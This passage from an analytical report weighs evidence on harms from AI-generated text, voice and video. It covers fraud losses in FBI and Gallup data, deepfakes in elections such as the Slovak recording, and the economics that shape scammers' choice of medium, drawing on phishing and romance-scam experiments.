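Ranking by complaints instead of losses changes the order. Extortion is second by complaints but fourteenth by losses, and the reverse is true of business email compromise. The loss total for business email compromise comes from only 135 complaints, so a single large theft could change it substantially. One the size of the 2024 Hong Kong transfer, about $26 million, would almost double it.

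Reported losses also varied by age. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses. Those aged 17 or younger filed 355 complaints and reported losing $126,391 in total, less than the average loss in an investment case. Ranking harms by money therefore gives almost no weight to harms to children.

### Which media are behind the investment losses?

The FBI describes two main uses of AI in investment fraud. Scammers use chat software to hold thousands of text conversations at once, each worded differently, and they use fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives to make an offer look genuine. A victim may well encounter both a celebrity promotion and a long conversation, as in the Tbilisi scheme.

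The ranking of media by money lost depends almost entirely on how one attributes the $632 million in investment losses. If fake video were decisive in just 27% of those losses, that share alone would exceed the losses from all the other listed crime types combined. If fake video only attracted victims and a written conversation then persuaded them, text might be responsible for most of the $632 million.

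Some indirect evidence suggests that text accounts for a large share of the losses. About 74% of AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency investment fraud of all kinds cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. According to the FBI, these scammers usually make contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, then quickly move the conversation to a messaging platform. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour. People can evidently run this fraud without AI, so even if AI wrote every message in a case, that would not show how much it had increased the scammers' takings.

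The size of the losses doesn't settle that question either. Losses reported in AI-related investment complaints were about 22% higher than in investment complaints in general ($145,100 compared with $118,500). AI may have made those scams more effective, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI, so a complaint about a bogus "AI trading program" would count even if people did all the deceiving. The label also misses victims who never realised they were talking to a machine. The FBI argues that there are many such victims, because the $632 million is a small part of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall. That is weak evidence, since the share would also be small if most of these scams didn't use AI.

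### Two claims about synthetic media

Raza cites the FBI's annual reports for the claim that the FBI has documented fraud using synthetic media "with reported losses in the billions". The 2025 figures do not support this. Reported AI-related losses total $893 million, including those involving written conversations and fake profiles as well as cloned voices and video.

Adding earlier years doesn't help, because the FBI marks the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024 in its tables for victims aged 60 and over. Raza states that IC3 has flagged incidents involving synthetic media since 2022 and charts a steep rise in such complaints, but it is hard to identify a published series that the chart could be based on.

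Raza also claims that voice-clone scam calls are the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported financial loss. The FBI has only one year of data under its AI label, and a growth rate needs at least two. It also has no category for voice clones. The closest is distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. The FBI's wording doesn't make clear whether all of these scams involved AI, so losses from cloned voices could be even smaller.

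Voice cloning may still be a serious problem. Criminals also use cloned voices in business email compromise and investment fraud, where much more money is at stake, and Raza is right that official figures could count such cases under broader categories. The claim about growth might be true, but the reports Raza cites can't establish it. They also give little evidence that calls to frightened relatives are a leading source of financial loss. If those calls are important, it would have to be because of how many people receive them and how distressing they are.

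### What victims told Gallup

A survey can reach people who never file a complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. Of these, 472 said that a scammer had tricked them or someone in their household out of money during 2025, and they reported that 12% of those scams involved AI or a deepfake. That is perhaps 57 people, who had only their own judgement to tell them whether AI was involved. The margin of error for questions put to the 472 is ±5.2 percentage points.

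Gallup estimates that scams of all kinds took $68 billion from 15.1 million adults, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The interval is wide because a few large losses dominate the average. Malek Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports that 56% of the scams cost $500 or less, but the mean loss was $5,578.

Applying the 12% to these totals gives roughly 1.8 million victims of scams that seemed to involve AI, and about $8 billion in losses. Combining the low ends of both ranges gives around $2 billion, and the high ends nearly $20 billion. These estimates are rough because they assume that scams involving AI cost victims about the same as other scams, and complaints to the FBI suggest that they cost more. Raza's "billions" could well be right as an estimate of actual losses to AI-related scams of every kind, though it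 is wrong as a description of the losses victims have reported to the FBI.

Gallup asked about "AI or a deepfake" together, so its results can't be separated by medium, but it also asked how scammers communicated. Victims said the main method was phone calls in 21% of scams, text messages in 19%, emails in 17% and direct messages in 16%. Written messages were therefore the main method in about half of all scams, and 70% of the scams that involved a phone call also involved text messages. These figures don't show whether a person or a machine wrote the messages, but they suggest that software that writes well could be useful in most scams, and a cloned voice in fewer.

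### Who is missing from the records

Victims reported only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or federal law enforcement. In a separate AP-NORC poll, 15% of victims reported to federal law enforcement, according to ASIS International. Victims in Gallup's survey reported 20% of scams with losses of $2,000 or more to these federal bodies, but only 3% of those with losses under $125. The FBI's figures therefore probably exaggerate the share of victims who fell for large investment frauds rather than losing $100 to a fake shop or job offer.

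Victims seem to stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to come of a report. Among those who told nobody, 75% didn't think reporting would get their money back, and 58% were unsure where to report.

For sexual images, shame is probably a bigger obstacle. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of someone unless the victim sends money or more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 and warns that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from seeking help. Sextortion doesn't require AI, and only 1,764 extortion complaints of any kind mentioned AI. Some victims of AI-made images also can't complain because they don't know the images exist.

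This makes it hard to test another of Raza's claims, that sexual images made by victims' peers are the largest deepfake harm by number of victims. The evidence includes counts of AI-made abuse images from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, and thousands of victims in South Korean schools. But one child can appear in many images, and Raza gives no estimate of the total number of victims. The claim is plausible but calls for caution, because an unknown fraction of the roughly 1.8 million people implied by Gallup's survey were victims of deepfakes, and even a modest fraction would be a large group.

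Press coverage also distorts the incident counts. Marchal and colleagues found their cases through news reports and a tool that monitors social media, and they acknowledge that fakes of real people may attract more coverage than other misuse. Such sources are more likely to miss covert operations and less noticeable harms. Counts based on the press therefore probably overstate video, which is easy to show on the news, and understate text, although nobody has measured by how much.

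Surveys by companies that sell protection tend to err in the other direction, towards very high numbers. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026), by the call-blocking app company Truecaller, found that 29.7% of 1,614 US adults said they had received a deepfake voice call impersonating a relative, celebrity or public figure. Nationally, that would be nearly 80 million people. Receiving a call is different from losing money, so the figure doesn't directly contradict Gallup's. But the respondents had no way to test the voices, and some may have counted any recorded call that sounded odd.

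Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* cites a figure from the security company McAfee that one in four people had been the target of a voice-clone scam or knew someone who had. Including people who only know a target can make a rare event look common. If each respondent would hear about a scam aimed at any of 50 acquaintances, and targets are spread at random, a quarter of respondents would say yes when just under 0.6% of people had been targeted.

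Gallup's survey also had funders with a stake in the results, including banks, AT&T and Meta. It is still the better guide because Gallup drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel and published its margins of error and the wording of its main questions.

### The leading medium by measure

The FBI and Gallup figures mostly describe Americans, so the rows on money and on people defrauded may not hold elsewhere.

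| Measure | Leading medium | Basis and reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported incidents, including errors | Text | 219 of 499 for Li and colleagues; holds however one assigns the multimodal cases |
| Reported misuse, 2023–24 | Images, with text close behind | 86 and 78 of 258 links for Marchal and colleagues; old, and dependent on press coverage |
| Reported misuse depicting a real adult, 2023–24 | Video, audio and images roughly level | 34, 31 and 27 links in the same data |
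| Reported misuse since 2024 | **Cannot fill** | The larger datasets of 2026 sort by kind of harm |
| Money reported lost | **Cannot fill** | Investment fraud is 71% of the FBI's AI-related losses and mixes text, video and audio |
| Growth in money lost | **Cannot fill** | The FBI's AI label covers only 2025 |
| People defrauded | **Cannot fill** | Gallup asked about AI and deepfakes together |
| People shown in fake sexual material | Images or video | True almost by definition; no count of victims separates the two |
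| Effect on a public outcome | **Cannot fill** | Neither incident counts nor complaints measure it |

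## Did deepfake videos change elections?

Nobody has shown that a video or audio deepfake decided a national election, though this doesn't prove that deepfakes had no effect. Because effects on votes are so hard to establish, most of the evidence consists of counts of fakes.

### Election fakes by medium

The most useful count by medium comes from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US think tank that tracked elections from autumn 2023. GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* covers 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. AI-made audio appeared in 69% of them, video in 55% and images in 20%. The figures add up to more than 100% because 44% of cases combined media, mostly audio with video. If all of those combinations were audio with video, about 25% of the cases were audio alone and 11% were video alone, so fake video usually came with a fake voice.

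Fact-checkers in India noticed something similar during the 2024 general election. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit invited the public to send suspicious audio and video over WhatsApp, and most submissions were videos. But full deepfakes were less common than videos with a synthetic audio track, according to ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections* (2024). A catalogue could easily list such a clip as a fake video even though AI generated only the audio.

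Counts like these may even overstate video's share. WIRED magazine kept a database of AI use in the 2024 elections, and its *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information* warns that AI video may be easier to identify than AI audio or text.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, has a larger dataset. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) found 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, with at least one incident in 80% of them. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. The headline figures combine audio, images, video and social media posts, so they can't be used to compare media.

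IPIE catalogued 69% of the incidents as harmful, based on how media reports portrayed them. In its press release, IPIE (2025) acknowledges that AI's effect on any particular election remains difficult to measure. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, has since made the dataset sound more alarming than it is. Its *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* calls all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation, even though it reports that 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

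Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only fakes that went viral. They confirmed 16 during the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Before the UK vote, they had identified AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. They found much more in the US presidential race, but their final report described the volume there as "still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

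| Dataset | What it counts | Cases | Split by medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMF | Significant deepfakes in 30 countries since autumn 2023 | 133 | Audio 69%, video 55%, images 20% |
| IPIE | Reported uses of generative AI in 50 national elections, 2024 | 215 | None in the headline figures |
| WIRED | Known uses of generative AI in elections worldwide, 2024 | 78 | None in the review described below |
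| Turing Institute | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes, UK election of 2024 | 16 | None in the published totals |
| Turing Institute | The same, French and European Parliament elections of 2024 | 11 | None in the published totals |

### How many were meant to deceive?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's database for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They coded a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to make viewers believe something false, such as that a candidate had said something they hadn't. They coded all other cases, including accidental chatbot errors, as non-deceptive. By this rule, 39 cases involved no intent to deceive. In one, a candidate in California who had laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

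Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used videos of politicians. That leaves 35 known attempts at political deception worldwide, in a year when about half the world's population could vote. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may have many gaps.

Their project and IPIE's measured different things, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with IPIE's 69%. A chatbot that gives voters wrong information does harm without anyone intending it. An obviously fake picture mocking a candidate could also look harmful to a journalist and still count as satire.

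For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. They argue that a human impersonator could have recorded the 2024 robocall in Joe Biden's voice. One video in the database turned out to have used a hired actor and no AI. These estimates are for single items, so they are a weaker guide to operations that need hundreds of different fakes.

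Many people chose to make fakes without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite counts in which these "cheapfakes" outnumbered AI-made content by seven to one in the US and by over twenty to one in Bangladesh. One cheapfake from India used jump cuts to remove the word "not" from an opposition politician's speech, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects similar figures. AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms during the 2024 elections. In a study of WhatsApp in India, it appeared in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages. These shares show that AI fakes were rare, but a single well-timed fake would barely change them.

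### The Slovak recording

The case most often cited in support of the forecast happened in Slovakia. On the morning of September 28, 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, someone created a short video. It showed a still picture of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist. On the soundtrack, voices like theirs discussed rigging the election, in a conversation that had never taken place. The sound was so poor that the video had subtitles.

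*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructs how the video spread. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, forwarded it to his public channel on the messaging app Telegram, where it drew more than 13,000 views. He had received it from a hidden account, which is as far back as the article traces it. At about 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on his two Facebook accounts, where it drew about 50,000 more views. The police published a warning about an hour later. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45 p.m. and published their finding shortly before 10 p.m. One of them estimated that the video got more than 100,000 views in total.

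Two rules made the fake harder to stop. The media blackout before the vote, which also applied to politicians, limited how widely anyone could debunk it. Schneier points out in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* that Meta's policy on manipulated media covered faked video of people speaking but not faked audio. Facebook still labeled the posts as false the same day, after AFP checked them.

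Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, then lost to Smer, whose leader, Robert Fico, had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Smer won by about 23% to 18%, although exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. Some reporters attributed the result to the deepfake. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), for example, said that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election.

The exit polls are poor evidence for this. An exit poll asks people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording persuaded to switch to Smer would probably have told the pollster they voted for Smer. A gap between the exit poll and the result therefore suggests a problem with the poll. A likely explanation, given by De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, is that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to take part.

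The size of the audience is another reason for doubt. Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 150,000 votes out of roughly 3 million. Even if every affected voter switched directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the recording would have had to change about 75,000 votes to decide who came first. That is most of the video's possible viewers if the estimate of 100,000 views is right, and many viewers followed pro-Russian politicians and were unlikely to support Šimečka anyway. The recording could have decided who came first only if it reached far more people through private messages and chain emails, which nobody could count. A smaller effect might still have mattered, since Slovak governments are usually coalitions and a minor party can need only a few more votes to enter parliament.

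De Nadal and Jančárik also describe an electorate that was unusually receptive to the story. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed claims that the vote would be manipulated. Parties had been warning of fraud since early that year, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*. Many voters also sympathized with Russia. These factors could explain Fico's victory without the recording, but they could also have made it more effective.

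Opinions still differ on whether the recording affected the vote. A vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, doubted that it had hurt the party. The party's own analysis suggested that undecided voters had moved towards it in the last days. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording did mobilise voters, but calls its analysis speculative. To settle the question, researchers would have needed to survey the same voters before and after the recording spread and ask whether they had heard it. It is probably too late to do that reliably.

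### Why the effects may have been small

Before 2024, Simon and Altay doubted that AI would endanger elections, and in a later review they give several reasons why it seems to have mattered so little.

First, it is hard to change how people vote. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In a later experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effects. Simon and Altay infer that AI-made material would face the same resistance.

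A second difficulty is getting people to see the material. AI makes messages easier to produce, but it doesn't make it easier to reach people who are already overwhelmed by other messages. Those who seek out false stories about a candidate tend to dislike that candidate already. Stockwell similarly concluded in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that people who consumed deepfakes in 2024 often already agreed with them.

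Politicians can also mislead people without AI by lying or misrepresenting real events. Their supporters will often believe them because they trust the source. Simon and Altay quote an Indian media entrepreneur who said her country "didn't need AI for misinformation" because politicians supplied plenty.

The evidence on advertising is strong, but it may not apply to the scenario that worried forecasters. Voters know that ads are meant to persuade them, while a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe would look like news. The experiments on ads did not test how voters respond to a new scandal they believe is real. The other two arguments apply more directly, since even a convincing scandal has to reach voters who might change their minds.

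Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in polls or turnout. That is reasonable for large effects, but an effect far too small to show up in a poll can still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Simon and Altay themselves think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

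Some effects may also be hidden from researchers. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that propaganda increasingly spreads through encrypted apps, and that studies that find low exposure to misinformation often cover only a few countries. GMF found that many election fakes first spread through WhatsApp groups. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reports a call for platforms to give researchers access to data on disinformation campaigns, which would at least make it easier to estimate how many people saw a fake.

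Deepfakes can also affect an election without changing anyone's vote. During the 2024 UK campaign, people circulated deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them. Stockwell warns that more cases like this could discourage women from standing. A study of election results would miss that harm, because women who decided not to stand would not appear in them.

### Elections since 2024

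Information about later elections is less complete. CIVICUS reports that no comprehensive data exists for 2025, partly because news coverage declined. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes disinformation that was more sophisticated and harder to debunk, attempts to reduce turnout, and financial scams. Some political parties made the problem worse by misusing AI themselves.

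The closest match to the original forecast came from Ireland. During the 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed a candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race, as the Scottish Election Study notes. The video had an obvious way of affecting the vote, since supporters who believed it would have no reason to turn out for her. Connolly won by a wide margin, so it clearly failed to change the result. But almost any fake would have failed in such a one-sided contest, and we can learn little from it about what might happen in a close one.

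Older methods were still in use in a Scottish by-election the same year. Reform UK spent an estimated £20,000 to £25,000 promoting a selectively edited video of the Scottish Labour leader, Anas Sarwar, with text attributing to him a promise he had not made in the original footage. The ads appeared on screens more than a million times, but Labour won the seat.

In the United States, the use of AI video grew enormously between 2024 and the midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute. By that count, the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024, and about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The total is more informative than the multiple, because the multiple implies a 2024 base of only about $60,000.

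According to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026), some campaigns used AI simply to replace stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. An unlabeled ad isn't necessarily false, but viewers have to judge for themselves whether the person on screen said the words.

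The forecasters mostly expected deepfakes to come from anonymous or foreign sources. Most misuse in 2024 did not come from campaigns, but the Social Science Research Council warned before the midterms that campaigns' restraint might not last. The scale of AI advertising in 2026 suggests that the warning was at least partly right. That scale is also the best evidence so far for the early forecast that AI video would become a normal part of politics.

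We can't tell from the spending figure whether the ads won votes. Democrats won the midterms even though groups opposing them ran most of the AI ads, so the ads evidently did not determine the overall outcome. But the president's party usually does badly in midterms, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. A month after the vote, no one seems to have published an estimate of the ads' effect, either overall or in any close race.

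### Did preparation prevent attacks?

Some people who had warned about deepfakes reply that 2024 went well because governments and platforms had listened. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, credits progress since 2016 for American resilience to foreign interference. It counts at least six Russian operations against the 2024 elections. CIVICUS lists other preparations, such as new laws, labels on AI content and partnerships between platforms and fact-checkers. In a 2023 survey of 29 countries, about three-quarters of respondents already believed AI made it easier to produce realistic false news.

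Preparation could have deterred people from making fakes or limited the damage once a fake appeared. The evidence for deterrence is weak. People used AI in most of the countries that held elections, and the six Russian operations show that foreign attackers had not given up. The large number of cheapfakes is consistent with deterrence, since many of the new rules covered only AI, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that cheapfakes were good enough.

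There is better evidence that preparation limited the damage. The Munich Security Conference notes that people quickly exposed fakes in the United States and Taiwan. Even in Slovakia, where conditions favoured the attacker, the police and fact-checkers responded within hours. But nobody knows how much further those fakes would have spread without a response, and CIVICUS warns against treating its list as a definitive explanation.

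A fair test would compare similar elections with different levels of preparation. Existing counts are a poor basis for one because they depend heavily on press coverage. GMF recorded 36 deepfakes related to the US elections and only four related to the UK's, a ninefold difference that preparation alone is very unlikely to explain. Later research may have the same problem. For example, *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) classifies AI use in the 2024 elections using two existing trackers.

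### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Deepfakes could also help politicians who never make one. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can claim that a genuine recording is AI-made. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

In the best-known example from 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that this differed slightly from the tactic researchers had expected, because Trump was denying evidence of an opponent's popularity rather than of his own misconduct. Ordinary candidates faced similar suspicions. Stockwell describes a British candidate who received abuse after an edited-looking profile picture led people to claim he did not exist.

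Simon and Altay consider the risk real but doubt that AI adds much to it, since politicians have always denied embarrassing facts. They cite a set of experiments in which the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely claimed the story was misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked when participants read about the scandal but largely failed when they watched a video of it.

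A small German experiment, which Simon and Altay also describe, tested whether deepfakes make people more suspicious in general. Participants who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that the clip was fake. They saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not check whether the suspicion lasted. A UK government review of the research similarly concludes that awareness of deepfakes can reduce trust in the media and government, but it found no clear evidence that false information significantly affects how people vote.

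If knowing about deepfakes is enough to make people suspicious, warnings about them could add to that suspicion even when few fakes circulate. False denials did little to discredit real videos in the American experiments, but those experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. Voters who have since seen many undisclosed AI ads during a campaign might more readily believe a politician who claims that a real video is fake.

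## How far does the cost of making a fake explain its use?

Falling costs are a good explanation for the sudden growth of AI-made child sexual abuse videos in 2025. They explain less about fraud, because criminals already had cheap ways to deceive strangers and making a fake often costs very little compared with what a victim pays.

### When cost matters to an attacker

An attacker who wants money can expect a profit of

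N(q × L − c) − F

where N is the number of attempts, q is the chance that an attempt pays, L is the average take when it does, c is the cost of each attempt, and F is the cost of setting up. Production cost is part of c, and also part of F if the attacker has to buy equipment or learn a skill first.

The table applies the formula to three schemes. All the numbers are invented.

| | Text messages | Live video calls | Automated video calls |
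| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts (N) | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an attempt pays (q) | 0.05% | 1% | 1% |
| Average take (L) | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost per attempt (c) | $0.50 | $200 | $2 |
| Set-up cost (F) | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit | $449,500 | $75,000 | $9,975,000 |

A text message costs 50 cents and brings in $5 on average. A video call costs $200 and brings in $1,000 on average, so it is still worth making, but the attacker can make only 100 of them. Text messages therefore earn about six times as much in total.

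Automation reverses the order, and nearly all of the gain comes from making 10,000 calls instead of 100. If the attacker still made 100 calls, cutting the cost of each to $2 would raise the profit only from $75,000 to $94,800. Cost per attempt matters most when it limits the number of attempts, for example because each one takes hours of a skilled person's time.

The example assumes that the ten-thousandth call is as likely to work as the first. In practice the attacker would run out of rich targets, and people would become more suspicious. But automated video would remain more profitable than text until the average take per call fell from $1,000 to about $47.

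The formula also shows why a high production cost doesn't rule out a medium. The fake meeting in Hong Kong brought in about $26 million, which would have justified almost any spending on video. If cost were the main influence, we would expect expensive fakes to be rare and aimed at rich targets, and cheap ones to be common and aimed at everyone.

### How costs have changed since 2019

The best price data is for text. In 2020 OpenAI began charging for access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. Companies usually charge per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) traces that price from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for a cheap model in February 2025, a 600-fold fall.

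That comparison is between models of different quality. The research group Epoch AI instead measured the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests, which fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. But running the best available models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Scammers can mostly ignore that increase, because a believable message doesn't require the best model.

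They also gain less from the falling price than one might expect from the 600-fold figure. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a text message from 50 cents to half a cent raises the profit by only 11%. Once a message costs much less than it brings in, further cuts in its cost add little profit.

The evidence on voice and video is weaker and mostly about effort, not price. The thieves who called the British energy firm in 2019 probably needed only commercial software, and by late 2023 a custom voice took a day to make and cost $25. *Audio deepfakes*, written during the 2024 election year by the German broadcaster DW's research team, DW Innovation, said that fake audio needed less data and computing power than fake video.

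The effort needed to make a fake seems to have fallen most for video. Chesney and Citron described a man who used about 380 photos to fake a video of one girl. By 2025, single applications could produce abusive imagery with minimal effort and no technical expertise, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline.

In the cases Marchal and colleagues collected from 2023 and early 2024, misuse depicting real adults involved video slightly more often than audio. If cost had decided which medium people used, fake audio should have been well ahead. Press coverage may have exaggerated video's share, but cost alone doesn't explain why so many people chose the harder medium.

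### Experiments with phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could replace the skilled work behind a targeted scam email. The 101 participants, recruited mostly through universities, expected to receive targeted marketing emails and were randomly assigned to one of four groups.

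The first group got a generic email adapted from ordinary spam, and 12% clicked the link. The second got an email, written by human experts, that offered a research position, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI system looked up each person online and wrote them a personal email, and again 54% clicked. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but a person could correct them before they were sent, which raised the rate only to 56%.

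With about 25 people in each group, the results show fairly clearly that the AI emails did better than the generic one. They can't show that AI did as well as the experts, because the true difference between the two could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

The larger difference was in cost. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per person researching and writing to four people by hand. The AI system did the same work for about four cents. They estimated profits by assuming that a successful scam earns $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. The 2.35% is the median rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers, so applying it to fraud is a guess.

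The table shows what these assumptions imply for each email if the scammer's time is worth $5.47 an hour, Heiding and colleagues' estimate of the average Russian wage. The last column uses a variation of their model.

| Per email | Written by AI | Written by experts | Written by experts, with the time divided among recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who clicked | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Expected take | $1.72 | $1.73 | $1.73 |
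| Cost | $0.14 | $2.74 | $0.12 |
| Profit | $1.58 | −$1.01 | $1.61 |

The first two columns support the cost explanation less strongly than they appear to. The emails work equally well, and the scam is profitable only at the lower cost of the AI-written ones. But the model counts 30 minutes of labour for every email written by a human expert, even though everyone in that group got the same one. If the 30 minutes are divided among the recipients, the human-written email is just as profitable as the AI-written ones.

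Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their expert email suited a small group of students and researchers and would probably do worse with a large, mixed audience. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. If they are right, AI's main advantage is that it can write something relevant to each of many different people, which lets a scammer increase N without a large fall in q. Brundage and colleagues predicted this in 2018.

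A scammer would also need to recover the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120, based on 260 hours of their own work. Under the table's assumptions, the scammer would break even after about 10,200 emails. If fewer clicks led to a payment, breaking even could take more than 54,000 emails.

The 2025 follow-up, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, shows how much the results depend on the message and the audience. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked at least one link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

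This study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't measure what AI added. The click rate was close to the 12% for generic spam in the earlier experiment, although the volunteers got up to three emails each. One email offered a free coffee at a charity event and used nothing personal except the recipient's name. The two groups were too different for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that the research behind an email matters more than whether AI wrote it.

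### Scam conversations and cheap labour

Romance-baiting takes weeks of text messages rather than a single email. The scammer builds a friendship or romance, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in the Southeast Asian compounds that run many of these scams. Most were trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust, largely by following scripts, which seems ideal work for automation. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 on said that staff used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

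However, none of them described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to hold the conversations. Text generation had become hundreds of times cheaper by then, but gangs could force trafficked people to work for very little.

Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as prices fall and police close compounds. They also tested whether AI could do the work. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, each for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

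Of the volunteers, 46% (10 people) did what the AI asked and 18% (4 people) did what the human asked. They also reported trusting the AI more. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. With numbers this small, the gap in compliance would be statistically significant on a standard test for paired results only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI.

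The experiment is still reasonable evidence that AI can keep up a friendly conversation for a week without being caught. It provides no evidence about whether AI could get strangers to start talking, because the volunteers had agreed to chat. Real scammers also have far more practice than the human partners did. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

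### Why scammers choose their victims

The time that conversations take also affects whom scammers pursue. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers use the first few messages to find out about a person's job, family and investments. They drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts.

Suppose a gang sends 100,000 opening messages at one cent each and 1,000 people reply. Twenty of them would eventually pay $10,000 each, but the gang doesn't know which. It can talk to all 1,000, or screen them and talk only to the 200 most promising, who include 15 of the 20.

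| Cost of each long conversation | Profit from talking to all 1,000 | Profit from screening first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | −$1,000 | $109,000 |
| $2 | $197,000 | $148,600 |

Choosing victims carefully turns a loss into a large profit for the gang when conversations are expensive. But once conversations cost almost nothing, screening reduces the gang's profit, because it gives up five victims to save very little. Cheap text could therefore spread harm to people scammers used to ignore, even if it made no message more persuasive.

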